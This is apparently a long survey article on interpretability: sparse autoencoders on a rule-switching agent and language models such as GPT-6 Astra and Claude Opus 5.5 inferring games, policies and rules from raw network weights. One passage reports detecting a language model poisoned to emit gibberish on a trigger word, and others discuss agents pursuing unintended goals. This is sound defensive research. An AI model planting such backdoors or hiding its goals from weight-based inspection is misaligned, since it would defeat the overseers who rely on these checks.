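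In the example episodes, the agent starts by trying rule 2. In one episode where rule 1 applied, it put a triangle in bucket 2, and the game rejected the move. It then put a triangle in bucket 3, which the game accepted, and continued with rule 1. When rule 2 applied, its first guess was right, and it continued with rule 2.

Even a perfect player can't avoid every mistake. If the two rules are equally likely, the first move fails half the time. Its result reveals the rule, so the player never has to fail again. The expected number of mistakes is therefore 0.5 per episode. A board has nine pieces, which gives an ideal error rate of

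0.5 / 9 ≈ 0.056

This counts mistakes per piece. Half the episodes take ten attempts and half take nine, so the rate per attempt is 0.5 / 9.5, or about 0.053. Tan and colleagues give no measured error rate for the trained agent to compare with the ideal. Their evidence that the agent probes and switches comes from example episodes.

### A sparse autoencoder trained to predict actions

The researchers recorded the agent's activations at the points where it chooses a column, a row and a bucket, then trained a sparse autoencoder on them. Let h be the recorded activations, z the feature strengths, D(z) the reconstruction of h, and ℓ the agent's scores for the possible actions. The autoencoder minimizes

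‖D(z) − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + 0.1 ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are standard and reward accurate reconstruction and few active features. In the third, G is a linear layer that predicts the agent's action scores from the features. This term pushes the autoencoder to find features that help predict the agent's next action.

Tan and colleagues then compared the features with eight labels: the four shapes and four buckets the agent could choose. A feature's **precision** for a label is how often a decision has that label when the feature is active. For each label, they selected every feature above a precision threshold. **Recall** is how often at least one selected feature is active when a decision has the label.

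For example, suppose the agent chooses a circle in 25 of 100 decisions:

| Feature | Decisions where it is active | Circle decisions among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the group consists of A and B. If they share seven circle decisions, together they cover 9 + 8 − 7 = 10 of the 25, a recall of 0.40. If their three false alarms are on different decisions, the group is active in 13 decisions, ten of them with circles. Its **group precision** is 10/13, or 0.77, lower than either feature's precision. Features in a group often share their correct detections but make different mistakes, so adding features can make the group much less precise.

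The summary score, **nAUC**, is the average recall as the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.98. Suppose that C adds five new circle decisions, which makes recall 0.60 when all three features qualify. Recall is then 0.60 up to a threshold of 0.5, 0.40 up to 0.8, 0.36 up to 0.9, and zero after that:

nAUC = (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.36 + 0.08 × 0) / 0.68 ≈ 0.41

A score near 1 means that even very precise features cover nearly every decision with the label. These are the results for 10,000 decisions that the researchers had kept out of the autoencoder's training:

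| Labels | nAUC | Recall at 0.8 | Group precision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The perfect bucket score is less impressive alongside a precision of 0.513. Each bucket should account for about a quarter of decisions, so a group with that precision and a recall of 1.000 is active in about half of all decisions, including about a third of those that use another bucket. A stricter threshold might improve precision, since the nAUC shows that recall stays almost perfect up to 0.98, but Tan and colleagues report group precision only at 0.8.

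One would also expect a high bucket score from this method. When the agent is about to choose a bucket, its activations must contain information about that choice, and the third term of the training objective rewards the autoencoder for preserving that information. The agent's action scores alone would probably do very well on the same test.

The autoencoder's thousands of features could also inflate the scores. A feature active in only one decision automatically has a precision of 1 for that decision's shape and bucket. If the same decisions are used to select features and to measure recall, many such features together can cover a label without any of them representing it.

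Tan and colleagues report no comparison with random features, which would help to show how much of their result depends on what the autoencoder learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made such comparisons by freezing parts of autoencoders at random values. On a test that predicts concepts from five features at a time, these partly frozen autoencoders scored within 3–8% of fully trained ones. The test differs from Tan and colleagues' measures, but it shows that matching features to concepts can work well even when training had little control over the features.

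### Did anyone decode the active rule?

The eight labels describe the agent's action, which anyone can see by running the network, and none of them is the active rule. Neither a shape nor a bucket alone reveals the rule, because under both rules the agent places every shape and uses all four buckets.

Even a linear probe given both the shape and bucket labels couldn't always identify the rule the agent is following. Each shape and each bucket appears exactly once under each rule, so whatever weights the probe uses, its scores for the four moves of rule 1 add up to the same total as its scores for the four moves of rule 2. The probe therefore can't score all four moves of one rule above its threshold and all four of the other below it.

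The shape and bucket together identify the rule the agent is acting on. If it puts a circle in bucket 1, it is acting on rule 2. But at the start of an episode the agent is only guessing, and the active rule may be rule 1. A record of the active rule would have to change with the game's feedback and affect what the agent does with every shape.

The best evidence of such a record comes from individual features. Tan and colleagues examined each one by looking at the 64 decisions where it was most active. One feature is active when the agent puts circles in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, and these moves succeed about half the time. Another is active when the agent puts squares in bucket 2, and these moves consistently succeed.

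Both fit the probe-and-switch strategy. An agent that starts with rule 2 will be right in about half of episodes. It uses rule 1 only after the game has shown that rule 2 doesn't apply, so its moves under rule 1 should succeed. The feature for squares therefore carries information about the active rule, but it could just represent the move "square to bucket 2". The network could have a separate feature for each move and no general record that rule 1 applies.

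The agent's second decision in an episode would be a good place to look for a general record of the rule, because the agent has just received the feedback that settles the rule but hasn't yet chosen its next piece. An analyst could train a linear probe to identify the active rule on episodes that began with a circle or a square, then test it on episodes that began with a star or a triangle. If the probe still worked, the network would probably have a common representation of the rule. Given what Mikulik and colleagues found, the analyst should also try the probe on an untrained network. To check whether the agent uses the representation, the analyst could copy it from a rule 1 episode into a rule 2 episode and see whether the agent changes buckets for all four shapes.

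*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports similar work on a transformer that predicts sequences. One of several hidden processes generates each sequence, and the network must infer which one to predict what comes next. The researchers trained a linear decoder to identify the hidden process from a vector in the network. They also copied this vector between runs, and concluded that it represents how likely each process is and that the network's predictions depend on it. The network was not a reinforcement-learning agent, but here the decoder's label was the hidden variable itself.

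### What a blind analyst could infer

Tan and colleagues chose shapes and buckets as labels because they already knew both rules, which linked shape to bucket regardless of colour or position. If the rules had depended on colour, an analyst with the same eight labels could still have obtained a high bucket score while missing what determined the bucket.

Suppose instead that an analyst has the autoencoder and recordings of the agent's episodes and can read the pieces and feedback, but doesn't know the rules. The feature for circles in bucket 1 would be a useful clue. The agent repeatedly makes the same opening move even though the move fails half the time, which suggests that something hidden varies between episodes. The agent then goes on to clear the rest of the board without mistakes, which it couldn't do if the game accepted moves at random.

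The analyst could then list which moves the game accepts in each episode. The accepted moves would form two sets of four, which are the two columns of the rule table. This would recover both rules completely, but the analyst could have made the list from the recordings alone, without examining the network's internals.

A truly blind analyst would have no recordings and would see the inputs only as numbered tokens. The analyst could learn from a feature at most that certain tokens tend to occur with output 1. They would not know that one token means "circle" and another means "rejected", or that the move associated with the feature fails half the time because its success depends on the game.

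Such an analyst could still experiment with the frozen network by giving it invented histories. Changing the single token that records a rejection should switch the agent from one set of buckets to the other for every shape. After many trials, the analyst might discover that the network switches between two mappings from one kind of token to the last output. The analyst would then know the structure of both rules but not their meaning. This method would also analyse the network's behaviour, and the activations would mainly help the analyst choose which tokens to change.

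## November 2026: naming the game from the weights alone

Nearly all the analysts so far could run the network they studied or had recordings of it in action. On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, described a test in which the analyst had neither. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks had learned to do. They also had Astra repair networks and write new ones, but only the reading tests show what can be learned from a trained agent's weights.

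### Four games on a labelled grid

Takehi and colleagues used PPO to train four policies on simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into bricks. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken up across a busy road. All four games use a 10 by 10 grid, and the network receives five numbers for each square, or 500 inputs in total. Each input has a weight to each of the 32 units in the first hidden layer, so this layer has 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights.

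*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) quotes the question. Astra was told that the weights belonged to one policy network that had learned to play a game on this grid, and was asked which game. It had to answer in a single reply and could not run code or use a calculator. Willison compared the prompts for the four games and found that only the weights differed, so the wording could not have favoured the right answer.

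Astra had one attempt at each network and no list of candidates. It named all four games correctly, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

However, the prompt did label the five input channels as agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame (Ahmed, 2026, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*). The "reward targets" label is the most helpful for finding a goal, because it identifies the objects that earn reward before the analyst has looked at any weights.

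### A map of the training games

The first layer of these networks is close to a picture of the game. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, trace this to how training changes weights. Let xᵢ be input i, wᵢₖ its weight to hidden unit k, and δₖ the sensitivity of the training loss L to that unit's total input. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weight, is then

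∂L/∂wᵢₖ = xᵢ δₖ

Suppose an input is 1 when the agent is on a certain square and 0 otherwise. If the agent never visits that square in training, xᵢ is always 0, so the gradient is too, and the input's 32 weights keep their small initial values. The overall size of an input's weights,

‖wᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ wᵢₖ²)

therefore shows roughly whether that kind of object ever appeared on that square.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) computed these sizes in three lines of Python and plotted them on the grid. The agent's map is a row along the bottom for Breakout, a column for Pong, the corridors of a maze for Pac-Man and a vertical band for Freeway. Goedecke thinks people could immediately recognize at least three of the games from these maps.

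In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) reports Takehi and colleagues' explanation of the Breakout answer: the agent's weights lie along the bottom row, so the agent must be a paddle, so the game must be Breakout. Only the first step comes from the weights, while the other two rely on general knowledge of video games.

The Pac-Man network is a purer example of reading. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) notes that Astra also drew a diagram of the maze. Takehi and colleagues had made their own small version of the game, so Astra could hardly have remembered where the walls were.

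These maps describe the environment the agent trained in more than the goal it pursues. If the cheese-seeking mouse had used a network like these, the weights for cheese would probably have stood out only in the corner region where cheese had appeared during training. An analyst could have identified that region from the weights without learning whether the mouse was seeking the cheese or the corner. The mouse's actual network is convolutional, so it has no such map in its weights.

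Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the experiment with three attempts per network. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights within each layer, which scrambles the maps, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

This control matters because a model can be right quite often by giving the same answer for most networks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for 7 of 8 shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

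Results from weaker models also show why one attempt per network is too few. Willison ran Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop and got correct answers for Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man, each in 45 to 65 minutes. In Goworek and colleagues' larger test, the same model was right in only 50 of 132 attempts, but that was still well above its 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

### Atari policies that see only the console's memory

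Kundu (2026) removed the grid in *Same Fix, Different Weights* by training policies on the Atari 2600 versions of Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway with the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of a picture. One byte might hold the ball's horizontal position and the next something unrelated, so the weights don't form a map. Every network has 128 inputs, 18 possible actions and 13,586 weights, so its shape shows only that the game is for the Atari.

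The prompt told Claude Opus 5.5 that the network had trained on an Atari 2600 game with memory bytes as its inputs, and it listed the 18 actions. It named no candidate games and allowed the answer "untrained / random weights". Kundu wrote the grading rules before the first attempt.

Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, while random guessing among the four games would average 5. It named Pong and Freeway correctly in all five attempts, Breakout in four and Ms. Pac-Man in none. Because Kundu trained only one network for each game and the results depended so much on the game, they are better treated as evidence about four networks than as 20 separate cases.

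The model's confidence averaged 0.71 for correct answers and 0.23 for wrong ones, and was never above 0.30 for Ms. Pac-Man. Ignoring every answer with confidence below 0.5 would have avoided the mistakes on the Ms. Pac-Man network, but would also have discarded some correct answers elsewhere.

Opus 5.5 also recognized that two networks were untrained, with confidences of 0.85 and 0.90. It identified one of them by the scale of its weights and by its biases, which were all exactly zero. A bias is a constant that a network adds to a unit's total input, and training almost always moves it away from zero.

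### What came from the weights and what from memory

In the printed weights, each line of the first layer holds the weights applied to one memory byte. Opus 5.5 picked out the lines with unusually large weights. Kundu separately calculated the size of every line and found that Opus's choices matched the largest ones almost exactly. In the Breakout network, these were bytes 99, 109, 70, 101, 105 and 103.

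The model then labeled some of the bytes, for example byte 99 as the ball's horizontal position. Neither the weights nor the prompt contains this information. The labels match AtariARI, a published list of what the memory bytes hold in various Atari games, and 18 of the model's 30 replies cited a known memory layout.

The main clue for Freeway was in the last layer. Six of the 18 actions include pressing up, and Opus 5.5 noticed that all six had positive biases, between 0.076 and 0.126. By themselves, biases this small raise an action's odds by only 8–13% relative to an action with zero bias. But Kundu's training method starts the biases at zero, so the six positive values are a sign that training favoured going up.

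| Network | Read from the weights | Added by the prompt or memory |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | All six "up" actions have positive biases | The prompt names the actions; the model knows a game about going up |
| Pong | A few bytes have unusually large weights | Byte 51 holds the height of the player's paddle |
| Breakout | Bytes 99 and 101 are among those with the largest weights | They hold the ball's position |
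| Ms. Pac-Man | Bytes 1–3, 18, 42, 47, 116 and 118 stand out | No remembered layout that fits |

Without recalling the game's memory layout, Opus 5.5 could tell which bytes mattered in Ms. Pac-Man but not what they held. It guessed Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge, Frostbite or Asterix, and in one reply it admitted that the evidence for Breakout was weak. An analyst who had never seen an Atari memory layout would have had the same difficulty with Pong and Breakout.

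Freeway is different because an analyst who had never heard of the game could have inferred from the biases and the action names that the agent tends to go up. That inference is the closest this experiment came to reading a pursued goal, although going up is only a tendency.

### Control tasks padded to the same shape

In another experiment, Kundu trained policies on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-jointed arm (Acrobot), rocking an underpowered car back and forth to get it out of a valley (MountainCar), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

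These tasks have 4, 6, 2 and 8 inputs, so the number of inputs alone would be enough to identify which one a network had trained on. To prevent this, Kundu padded them all to the same shape, with extra inputs that were always zero and extra actions that duplicated real ones. The prompt included the size of each layer and a statement that the network had trained on "a widely used RL benchmark environment", but no mention of the padding.

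The first version had 8 inputs and 4 actions. Kundu had overlooked that LunarLander normally has this shape, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts on trained networks. Its confidence averaged about 0.82 when it was wrong, no lower than when it was right.

In the padded CartPole, actions 0 and 2 do the same thing, as do actions 1 and 3, so the network gives the two actions in each pair nearly equal scores. Opus 5.5 noted this in every CartPole attempt, but attributed it to LunarLander's two side engines instead of treating it as evidence against LunarLander.

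The two exceptions were correct answers for MountainCar. One of that network's inputs had weights as large as 17, while the other inputs' weights were at most 0.8. Opus 5.5 inferred that this input had a tiny range and recognized it as the car's velocity, which stays between −0.07 and 0.07. At full speed, a weight of 17 contributes about 1.2 to a unit's total, so the input has much less influence than its weights suggest.

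The second version had 10 inputs and 5 actions, which matches none of the usual control tasks. It does match one of the agents in simple_adversary, a benchmark for several interacting agents, and this became the answer in 21 of 28 attempts. These are the scores for both versions, not counting attempts on rearranged copies of the networks:

| Network | 8 inputs, 4 actions | 10 inputs, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|
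| CartPole | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Acrobot | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| MountainCar | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| LunarLander | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Total | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The score on LunarLander fell from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5, which is good evidence that the perfect score came from the shape. A model that always answered "LunarLander" would have scored 5 of 20 in the first version without reading any weights.

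In the second version, Opus 5.5 was right in all 7 replies that mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in all 21 that did not. The weights of at least some of the networks therefore contained enough information to identify the task, but the model usually answered with a familiar benchmark of the right shape. Correct replies took 5,600 to 28,800 output tokens, compared with about 2,000 for the usual wrong answer. More reasoning might have helped, but noticing the padding could also have made those replies longer. Kundu did not test a prompt that mentions the padding, which would give away part of the solution.

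This time, the model's confidence averaged 0.35 for wrong answers and 0.67 for correct ones. But its wrong answers in the first version had a confidence of 0.82, so its confidence is unreliable when the shape happens to match a famous task.

Opus 5.5 also recognized all six untrained networks in these two versions as untrained, so it doesn't simply name a task for any weights it receives. It could still recognize that a network is trained and then guess the task from the network's shape, and it mostly did that here.

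### Inputs that training never touched

One Acrobot reply detected the padding with an argument that works for any task. A padded input is always zero, so by the gradient formula above, training never changes its weights. The remaining problem is to recognize weights that have never changed.

Kundu's training method starts from an orthogonal initialization, in which the rows of weights for different inputs are perpendicular. Two rows are perpendicular if multiplying their entries pair by pair and adding up the products gives zero:

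Σₖ wᵢₖ wⱼₖ = 0

Take three inputs with three weights each, using made-up numbers. Inputs A and B are padding, and input C is real:

| Input | Weights before training | Weights after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0 |
| B | −0.8, 0.6, 0 | −0.8, 0.6, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 1.4 |

Before training, the sum is zero for every pair. After training, it is still zero for A and B, since −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. For A and C it is now 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46, and for B and C it is −0.40 + 0.12 = −0.28. An analyst who sees only the last column can therefore infer that A and B probably never received a signal. In a real network with many weights per row, trained rows are very unlikely to stay exactly perpendicular by chance.

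Opus 5.5 used this reasoning to count six live inputs among the ten and concluded that the task was Acrobot. Counting the live inputs requires no knowledge of any game or task, so a blind analyst could also do it from the weights alone, provided that the network started from an orthogonal initialization. But inferring Acrobot from six inputs again requires knowing the standard benchmarks.

The result shows which inputs ever varied in the environment, but not what they measured or how they responded to the agent's actions. It also shows nothing about the goal.

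### Why reordering the hidden units tests so little

As a further control, Kundu showed Opus 5.5 copies of each trained network with the hidden units in a different order. Reordering the units doesn't change the function the network computes, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. A model that can read the weights should therefore give the same answer, but one that had memorized a particular weight file might fail. On the Atari networks, Opus 5.5 was right in 6 of 8 attempts on reordered copies, close to its 14 of 20 on the originals.

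This result was almost guaranteed, because Opus 5.5 reads a network line by line. Reordering the hidden units changes the order of the 64 weights from byte 99, but they stay on line 99 and their overall size is the same. The biases of the 18 actions don't move. The test for perpendicular rows also gives the same result, because both rows change order in the same way. Kundu therefore calls the control close to trivial.

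In the second version of the control tasks, the model was right in 1 of 8 attempts on reordered copies, compared with 6 of 20 on the originals. Kundu attributes the difference to chance. If the seven correct answers had been spread at random among the 28 attempts, at most one would have fallen on the reordered copies about a third of the time.

A stronger control changes what the inputs or outputs mean. Ahmed tried this with image classifiers, using a prompt that gave Opus 5.5 no class names. One network sorted photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of vehicles and animals, into ten classes. In the dataset's usual order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, but Ahmed moved them to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 still correctly grouped these four outputs together, but it named the classes according to the usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. For example, it took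 output 2 for birds when that output stood for airplanes.

For the Atari networks, the equivalent would be to reorder the memory bytes. The same bytes would stand out but have new addresses, so a reader who relied on remembered addresses would misidentify them. Kundu suggests such a test, in which the reader would know about the reordering and so could not use the published layout. It would show how much of the score of 14 out of 20 depends on that layout.

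### How much the prompts gave away

Opus 5.5 read all three kinds of network, and its score was lower when the prompt disclosed less:

| Networks | What the prompt disclosed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grid games (Goworek and colleagues) | The grid and the role of each channel, including reward targets | 12 of 12 |
| Atari games (Kundu) | The console, that the inputs are memory bytes, and the names of the actions | 14 of 20 |
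| Padded control tasks (Kundu) | The size of each layer and that the task is a common benchmark | 7 of 20 and 6 of 20 |

The networks also differed in other ways, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline. But that explanation fits how the model reached its answers.

None of these cases is fully blind. In the grid games, the reader knew what the inputs meant and which objects earned reward, so it had more information than Takehi and colleagues' phrase "just by looking at the raw weights" suggests. For Atari, the prompt named no games, but a reader who knows the console has a list of 60 or more candidates. Opus 5.5 also knew what the inputs meant for games whose memory layout it remembered, although the prompt didn't include this information. The control tasks come closest to a blind test, but the reader still knew that the answer was a well-known benchmark.

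A language model is hard to place on this scale because its training may let it recognize a published environment from a single number. A human analyst knows roughly what they have been told about a network. Withholding information from a language model's prompt therefore makes the test blind only if the model can't recall that information from training.

### The name of a game is not the agent's goal

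A reader who names the game has identified the environment and can then supply the game's usual objective, which works if the agent pursues that objective. For the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, a reader who answered "CoinRun" would be right about the game but would probably add, wrongly, that the agent was trying to get the coin. The reader would give the same answer for an agent that did go after coins.

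None of the networks in the naming experiments was designed to test this, and Kundu graded only the names. A closer test is one of Kundu's repair experiments, which used a MountainCar policy trained with an extra reward for moving right at every step. The policy always pushed right and never built up enough momentum to leave the valley. Given the game's source code, the weights and a recorded episode, Opus 5.5 correctly diagnosed the constant pushing to the right, but in five attempts it never guessed the extra reward. Kundu points out that the reward could not be known from the prompt. The name "MountainCar" would have been correct for this policy too, but it would have suggested an agent trying to reach the flag at the top of the hill.

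A reader can supply an objective from memory only for a familiar game, so Goworek and colleagues also tested Astra on games of their own.

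## November 2026: reading rules that have no familiar name

A reader can't describe from memory a game or rule it has never seen, especially one drawn at random, so a correct description must come from the weights, the prompt or luck.

### Three games built for the test

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on Whac-A-Mole, which Takehi and colleagues had not used, and on two games of their own design. In one, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. In the other, the player is stuck on the middle row, and pressing up or down fires at targets above and below. They kept the same grid and the same prompt with its labelled channels, and gave Astra three attempts at each network.

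Astra recovered the layout in every attempt. It found the nine holes of Whac-A-Mole and named the game all three times. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained for 10 million steps instead of a billion, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six, which it could not have done from memory.

Working out what the actions do was much harder. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by standing on its square and choosing "do nothing", but Astra inferred that stepping onto the mole was enough. In one attempt at the shooting game, Astra worked out that up and down must fire shots, because the agent never leaves its row but has strong weights for those actions. It missed this in the other two attempts. In all three attempts at the asteroid game, Astra described the layout almost exactly, but it called the game Frogger and didn't notice that the ship fires the bullets.

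Some of these facts may not be in the weights, because an asteroid can dodge bullets without any record of where they come from. The weights should contain the way to hit a mole, because the trained network has to give "do nothing" a high score when the agent and a mole share a square. A reader could discover this by following the agent and mole inputs through both hidden layers, but that takes far more work than seeing which first-layer weights are large.

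### A policy's moves, read from its weights

Free-form descriptions of a game are hard to score. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) describes a test with exact answers. It uses policies for repeated games in which two players choose between two actions, usually called cooperate and defect, in every round. Each policy is a recurrent network with 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights that chooses its next action based on the opponent's actions so far.

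The reader was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mid-size open model, working without tools. It had to state the policy's action before any moves and after every sequence of one, two or three moves by the opponent (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories).

A made-up network with only two hidden units, a and b, shows what this involves. Let d be 1 if the opponent has just defected and 0 otherwise. Both units start at 0, and after each round their new values are

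a′ = max(0, a − 2b + d)

b′ = max(0, a − 2b + d − 1)

The policy defects if a − 2b is above 0.5, and otherwise cooperates.

| Opponent's moves so far | a | b | a − 2b | Policy's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Defect, cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Defect, defect | 2 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Defect, defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | Defect |

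This policy defects whenever the opponent has defected an odd number of times, a rule with no familiar name. A reader can fill in the table with arithmetic alone, but to recover the program behind it, they also have to notice that a = 0, b = 0 and a = 2, b = 1 always lead to the same behaviour. The network therefore has two states, and each defection by the opponent switches it between them.

DeepSeek's model got all fifteen actions right in 34 of 36 replies, and 528 of 540 actions right overall. Flipping a coin for each action would produce a perfect reply once in 32,768 tries. Chance is too low a baseline for famous policies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because a reader could recognize the policy and fill in the table from memory.

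The better evidence comes from twelve replies about randomly generated policies with no name. Ten were exact, and the other two gave the right actions shifted by one position. These replies cover only four networks, with three replies per network. The model was also right in all six replies about networks with shuffled weights, but a shuffled network might just repeat one action, which would be easy to report.

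### Constructed weights and trained weights

In the fifteen-history test, a program compiled each policy directly into a network's weights, with no training. The construction is plain to see in the "canonical" networks, and the model was right in all 21 replies about them. For the "obfuscated" networks, Crayton reordered the hidden units, added spare ones and rescaled the rest. For example, multiplying every weight into a unit by 10 and dividing every weight out of it by 10 leaves the behaviour unchanged. The model was right in 13 of 15 replies about these networks, and the two shifted replies were the only errors.

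Trained networks appear only in a separate task, in which the model had to recover the whole program. Crayton checked the model's answers against the network on every opponent sequence of up to ten moves. On the six policies available in all versions, the model succeeded in all 18 replies for trained networks, all 18 for obfuscated ones and 16 of 18 for canonical ones. So training alone does not make a network of this size unreadable.

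But these networks learned by imitating a known program's moves, not from reward, and Crayton kept only those that copied it exactly. An agent trained on reward may not contain an exact program. In both tasks, the answer covers only the policy's behaviour, which anyone could also find by running the network, and not the payoffs that would make that behaviour worthwhile. When Crayton changed one of a good policy's actions into a mistake and described the policy's opponents to the model, the model found where the policy first went wrong in only 5 of 18 replies.

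*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) compares constructed and trained weights on a much larger scale. Its benchmark has 210 tasks on small networks, including reading, repairing and compressing them. Astra could write Python programs and run each network up to 50 times. It passed all 478 scored attempts on constructed weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved weights learned from data.

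One of the constructed networks contained six counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each output takes to repeat. If one counter repeats every 4 steps and another every 6, an output that depends on both can take 12. With six counters, the answer could exceed 10 trillion steps, while one run of the network showed only 1,024. In all 20 attempts, Astra read the counters' periods from the weights, without running the network, and calculated an answer it could not have remembered or observed.

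Missing data also contributed to Astra's failures on learned weights. In 228 of the 243 failures, the correct answer depended partly on how the network treats real data, such as photographs, that Astra never saw. When the answer did not depend on unseen data, Astra failed on learned weights only 6% of the time.

Networks that people or programs construct also look very different from trained ones. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026), language models designed networks for unpublished games. In these networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls the networks programs in network form.

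Such a network can be readable even to an analyst who knows almost nothing about the game. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a Breakout network that Astra had written, with only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. The two models could use Python but not run the network, and in one version of the test they were told nothing about the game. Both worked out that the inputs form a 10 by 10 grid and wrote a program that gives the same outputs as the network in every board situation. This is the closest result to a successful blind reading of an agent, but the network was written as a program rather than trained. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all its weights, and most of them are small.

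### What the weights mean

Besides the classifier with reordered outputs, Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 classifiers for other kinds of pictures, each with about 125,000 weights. Opus had no tools. It saw the weights and a description of the layers, but not the names of the datasets. Its answers combined accurate calculations with bad guesses about what the results meant.

For example, Opus 5.5 correctly inferred that some networks had stopped training after about three updates. These networks store running averages that start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update. It found values near 0.73, which is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9.

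However, for a satellite-picture classifier with 99.57% accuracy, it answered with 70% confidence that the pictures showed animals. It found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, which stood for trees, but labelled that output "frog".

Goworek and colleagues trained a language model to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger word appears. Astra then had to pick the poisoned model from a pair by reading the weights. It was right in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoned examples were spread through training and in 7 of 10 when they came at the end. Guessing would give 5. Astra never found the trigger word or described the behaviour. When the examples were spread out, its evidence was that some very rare tokens had been trained in one model and not in the other.

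*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) also includes reading as one of its five tracks. The reading track's ten tasks include identifying a policy's training environment and finding out what extra training taught a language model. The readers could analyse the weights with code but could not run the networks. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.928 out of 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.470. These scores are lower limits, because any attempt flagged by the automatic audit counts as zero until someone reviews it.

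Marasini and colleagues scramble the hidden parts of each network so that remembered positions don't help. The scrambling leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so it has the same weakness as Kundu's reordered copies. They also give no chance level for the reading tasks, which makes a score such as 0.470 hard to interpret.

| Test | Networks | What the reader had | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
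| New games (Goworek and colleagues) | Three policies trained on reward | Weights, grid, roles of the channels | Layout found every time, actions mostly misunderstood | No fixed level |
| Fifteen histories (Crayton) | 12 constructed policies | Weights and the list of histories | 34 of 36 exact | 1 in 32,768 |
| Naming the dataset (Ahmed) | Nine trained classifiers | Weights and layer descriptions | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 by always answering CIFAR-10 |
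| Reading track (Marasini and colleagues) | Ten tasks, from small policies to language models | Weights, task description, code | 0.470 to 0.928 | Not given |
| Reading tasks (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani) | Constructed and trained networks | Weights, code, up to 50 runs | 60 of 60 without unseen data, 65 of 126 with it | Below 1% |

### Readers trained for the job

General-purpose language models had no special training for these tests, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Another approach is to train a reader on many networks whose answers are known.

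Moulin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, trained networks to predict from an agent's weights how well it would score on new levels. One kind of predictor received the weights arranged like a picture, and another received summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance. These are the correlations between predicted and actual scores:

| Game | Weights as a picture | Summary statistics |
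|---|---|---|
| A small maze game | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

Each game needed its own predictor, and the useful statistics differed between games. Even a perfect prediction would reveal little about the agent's goal, because a CoinRun agent can score well on ordinary levels without pursuing the coin.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model to read transformers that have about 2,000 weights. They first trained it to calculate a transformer's output. When it had to work through a whole block of layers at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%. They found that a classifier that ignored the block's weight matrices scored 45.1%, so the model had learned to ignore them too. After they split the calculation into small steps for the model and left the rest to ordinary code, accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

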